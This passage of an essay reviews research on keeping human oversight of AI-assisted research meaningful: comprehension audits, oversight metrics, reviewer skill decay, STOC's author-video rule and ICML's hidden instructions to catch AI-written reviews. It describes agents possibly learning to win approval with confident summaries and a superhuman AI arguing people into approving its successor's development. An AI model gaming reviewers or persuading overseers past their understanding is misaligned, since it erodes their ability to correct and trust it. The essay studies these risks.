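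There is no direct evidence yet that contributions people understand contain fewer faults, though this is plausible. The planned pilot would not provide such evidence. Two outside auditors would conduct 22 audits over about three months. They would grade separately to see whether they agree at least 90% of the time, and record how often they find small gaps. A failure would have no binding consequences. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood everything or the test was too easy.

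The gate might also block sound work. Engineers can prove that an unusual adder circuit gives the right sums without understanding why the circuit works, but under the grading guide, a team should explain why its code works. A strict auditor could fail them. It would be more sensible to accept the proof if the engineers understood the specification and the limits on the inputs, but the guide doesn't settle this.

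### Three measures of AI-assisted review

Chan and colleagues define oversight as requiring both understanding and control. They propose measures that a company could collect continuously, three of which are directly relevant to AI-assisted review.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it takes to collect |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How often people adopt an AI's recommendation almost unchanged, and how often its warning changes their minds | A survey at each major decision, such as launching a training run |
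| Researchers' time | How much time people spend reviewing AI output, compared with other work | Software that classifies what is on their screens, and an answer to privacy concerns |
| Retrospectives on faults | How many faults got past each kind of review, how serious they were and how long they took to surface | Labels for AI-written work and the review it received, plus long-term tracking of faults |

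The survey is easy to run once a company has chosen which decisions to include, but researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. Companies may also be unwilling to share the answers, which could reveal their strategy. The survey would be most useful alongside a record of what the AI recommended, so that someone could check the answers against it.

Time data could show whether review is keeping up. If a team merges three times as much code and spends the same number of hours reviewing it, each line gets a third of the time. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,135 public projects, where regular contributors submitted almost three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. By June, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their earlier rate for changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. This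 drop doesn't prove that people paid less attention, because the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to discuss.

A company would learn the most from retrospectives, though Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort. Retrospectives record how much an AI helped with each human review, so a company could compare changes that people reviewed alone with changes they reviewed with AI. The comparison could easily mislead, because a company that sends its hardest changes to people working alone may find more faults in those changes even if those people did a better job. The company could avoid this by randomly assigning similar changes to different kinds of review, but it would still count only the faults that somebody eventually found.

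Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures has a threshold at which a company should stop. They propose indicators of their own, such as how long people spend inspecting an agent's output, but only to help auditors decide where to look. Companies could also test the two approaches against each other. If contributions that did badly in an audit later turned out to have more faults than those that did well, that would provide the missing evidence for using understanding as a gate.

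### Why understanding may decay

Companies may need such tests because reviewing an AI's work can make people worse at reviewing it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

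Some people never gain the understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Others have the skill but stop checking the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

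It is less certain that experts lose skills they already have. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weak evidence that an engineer with ten years' experience will forget how to debug training code.

People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent carries out a long series of actions that the person is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These arguments explain why adapting could be hard, but only tests of the same engineers over several years could show whether they are getting worse.

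The agents may change as well. If developers train them on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts a confident summary rewards the agent for writing more summaries like it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Companies could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and they could plant errors in agents' output. A reviewer who missed the errors would get a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to rate people's performance.

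Unlike a comprehension audit, these exercises test whether anyone on a team has enough practice to spot a fault in the next change. A team might explain last month's change perfectly because one member studied it for a week, yet have nobody with that practice.

### Research that people and AI do together

People might keep more of their understanding if they went on doing the research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research lab FAIR, argue that developers should build AI to do research with people, not in place of them. They want developers to go beyond coding agents and create benchmarks and training data for collaboration itself, so that AI gets better at choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors with people. They expect this "co-improvement" to produce breakthroughs faster than an AI that improves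 itself alone, and to be more transparent and easier to steer.

The paper contains no experiment. Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI will make faster progress together because they are good at different things, but they also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, so this advantage should shrink. They wrote that people were still doing most AI research. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Their argument that working together helps people steer AI holds for longer, because people who take part at every stage have more chances to object.

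Researchers who take part in the work may still not know when to object. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers an arrangement in which AI does all the work of building its successor and people approve each step. They may stop understanding the steps and carry on because the AI argues that doing so is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque system labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, researchers will find it harder to resist a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable AI.

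Conitzer adds that the speed of the process or the complexity of the decisions could shut people out even if the AI tried to include them. Their feedback might then be no more useful than a dog's opinion on whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

The bail comparison applies wherever the AI supplies both the idea and the reasons for accepting it, but not to Weston and Foerster's whole plan, because they want people to do much more than approve steps. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiments also worked with an AI, and they learned less.

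Developers could test whether researchers who work with an AI collaborator still understand the work. After a joint experiment, the human partner would explain the result without the AI's help and predict what would happen if one part of the set-up changed. A benchmark that scored the AI on its partner's answers would reward it for leaving people better informed, which is what Weston and Foerster hope for.

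### A conference that makes authors explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced a simple test of understanding by requiring a video with every paper submitted for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their results at the conference. The committee calls the new rules experiments.

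STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes by at least one author, who should be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but one of them has to give the talk. They may not use the video to supply a missing proof or correct an error in the paper. If they don't upload a video in time, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn.

STOC's *Call for Papers* keeps the written paper as the main object of review, and reviewers don't have to watch the videos. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, which would make at least 555 hours of video, so reviewers will probably watch closely only when they have doubts. Nobody can say how much difference the videos made before the decisions go out on 1 February 2027.

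The rule is much easier to satisfy than a comprehension audit. Authors had two weeks between the paper and video deadlines, could record as many attempts as they liked, and could read out an AI-written explanation. Nobody asked them questions as they spoke. In the invented audit of the experiment tool, the team lead's first explanation was good, and the gap in understanding appeared only when the auditor asked follow-up questions. The videos will probably expose authors who can't explain their paper at all, but few who understand it only superficially.

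A live conversation would test understanding better. According to IT之家, Frank Calegari, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, argues that a half-hour face-to-face conversation is enough to distinguish a job candidate with a clear research vision from one who mass-produces poor results. This is one professor's judgment about hiring, but a similar conversation about a few randomly chosen papers would take little effort to add to the STOC rule.

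### Delays, prepared answers and very large systems

Audits would slow research down. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting setup. Seven hours is little for a large company, but researchers would also spend time understanding work that they would otherwise have merged, and a failure could delay a release. The proposal is meant to add this time, but nobody knows how many faults it would prevent.

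Bodkin and colleagues eventually want the law to require audits, because a company that accepted them when its competitors did not could fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to employees', but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work. Few people have the expertise to conduct such audits.

Some people would try to pass the test with answers an AI had prepared. The International Conference on Machine Learning requires authors to review other submissions and banned them from using AI to do so. Its organisers hid instructions in the papers for any AI reading them to include certain phrases in its review. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, this caught about 2% of authors. The true share who used AI was probably higher, because anyone who noticed the odd phrases could delete them.

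Cheating would be harder in an audit, where the team doesn't know the questions in advance and has to answer follow-ups on the spot. But a promise not to blame anyone doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because a failure still delays the release. Cramming is less of a problem than bluffing, because someone who studies the code the night before does understand it by morning, which is useful to the company. But cramming also hides the fact that nobody understood the code when they approved it, so auditors look for notes and decisions from that time, although an agent could have written those too.

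Nobody understands all of a large system, and the audit doesn't require anyone to. As in Hardwig's physics collaboration, different people can answer for different parts. If an expert leaves, those who keep building on that person's work have to learn it within a set period. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

The test can still miss faults that arise between parts of a system. The engineer who switched a function from bytes to megabytes and the team whose program breaks as a result can each explain every line they are responsible for. An auditor might uncover the problem by asking what else uses the function, but agents can create such connections faster than any team can list them. Auditors could sometimes examine a connection itself and question people from both sides. They might find that agents built it and that no one on either side can explain it.
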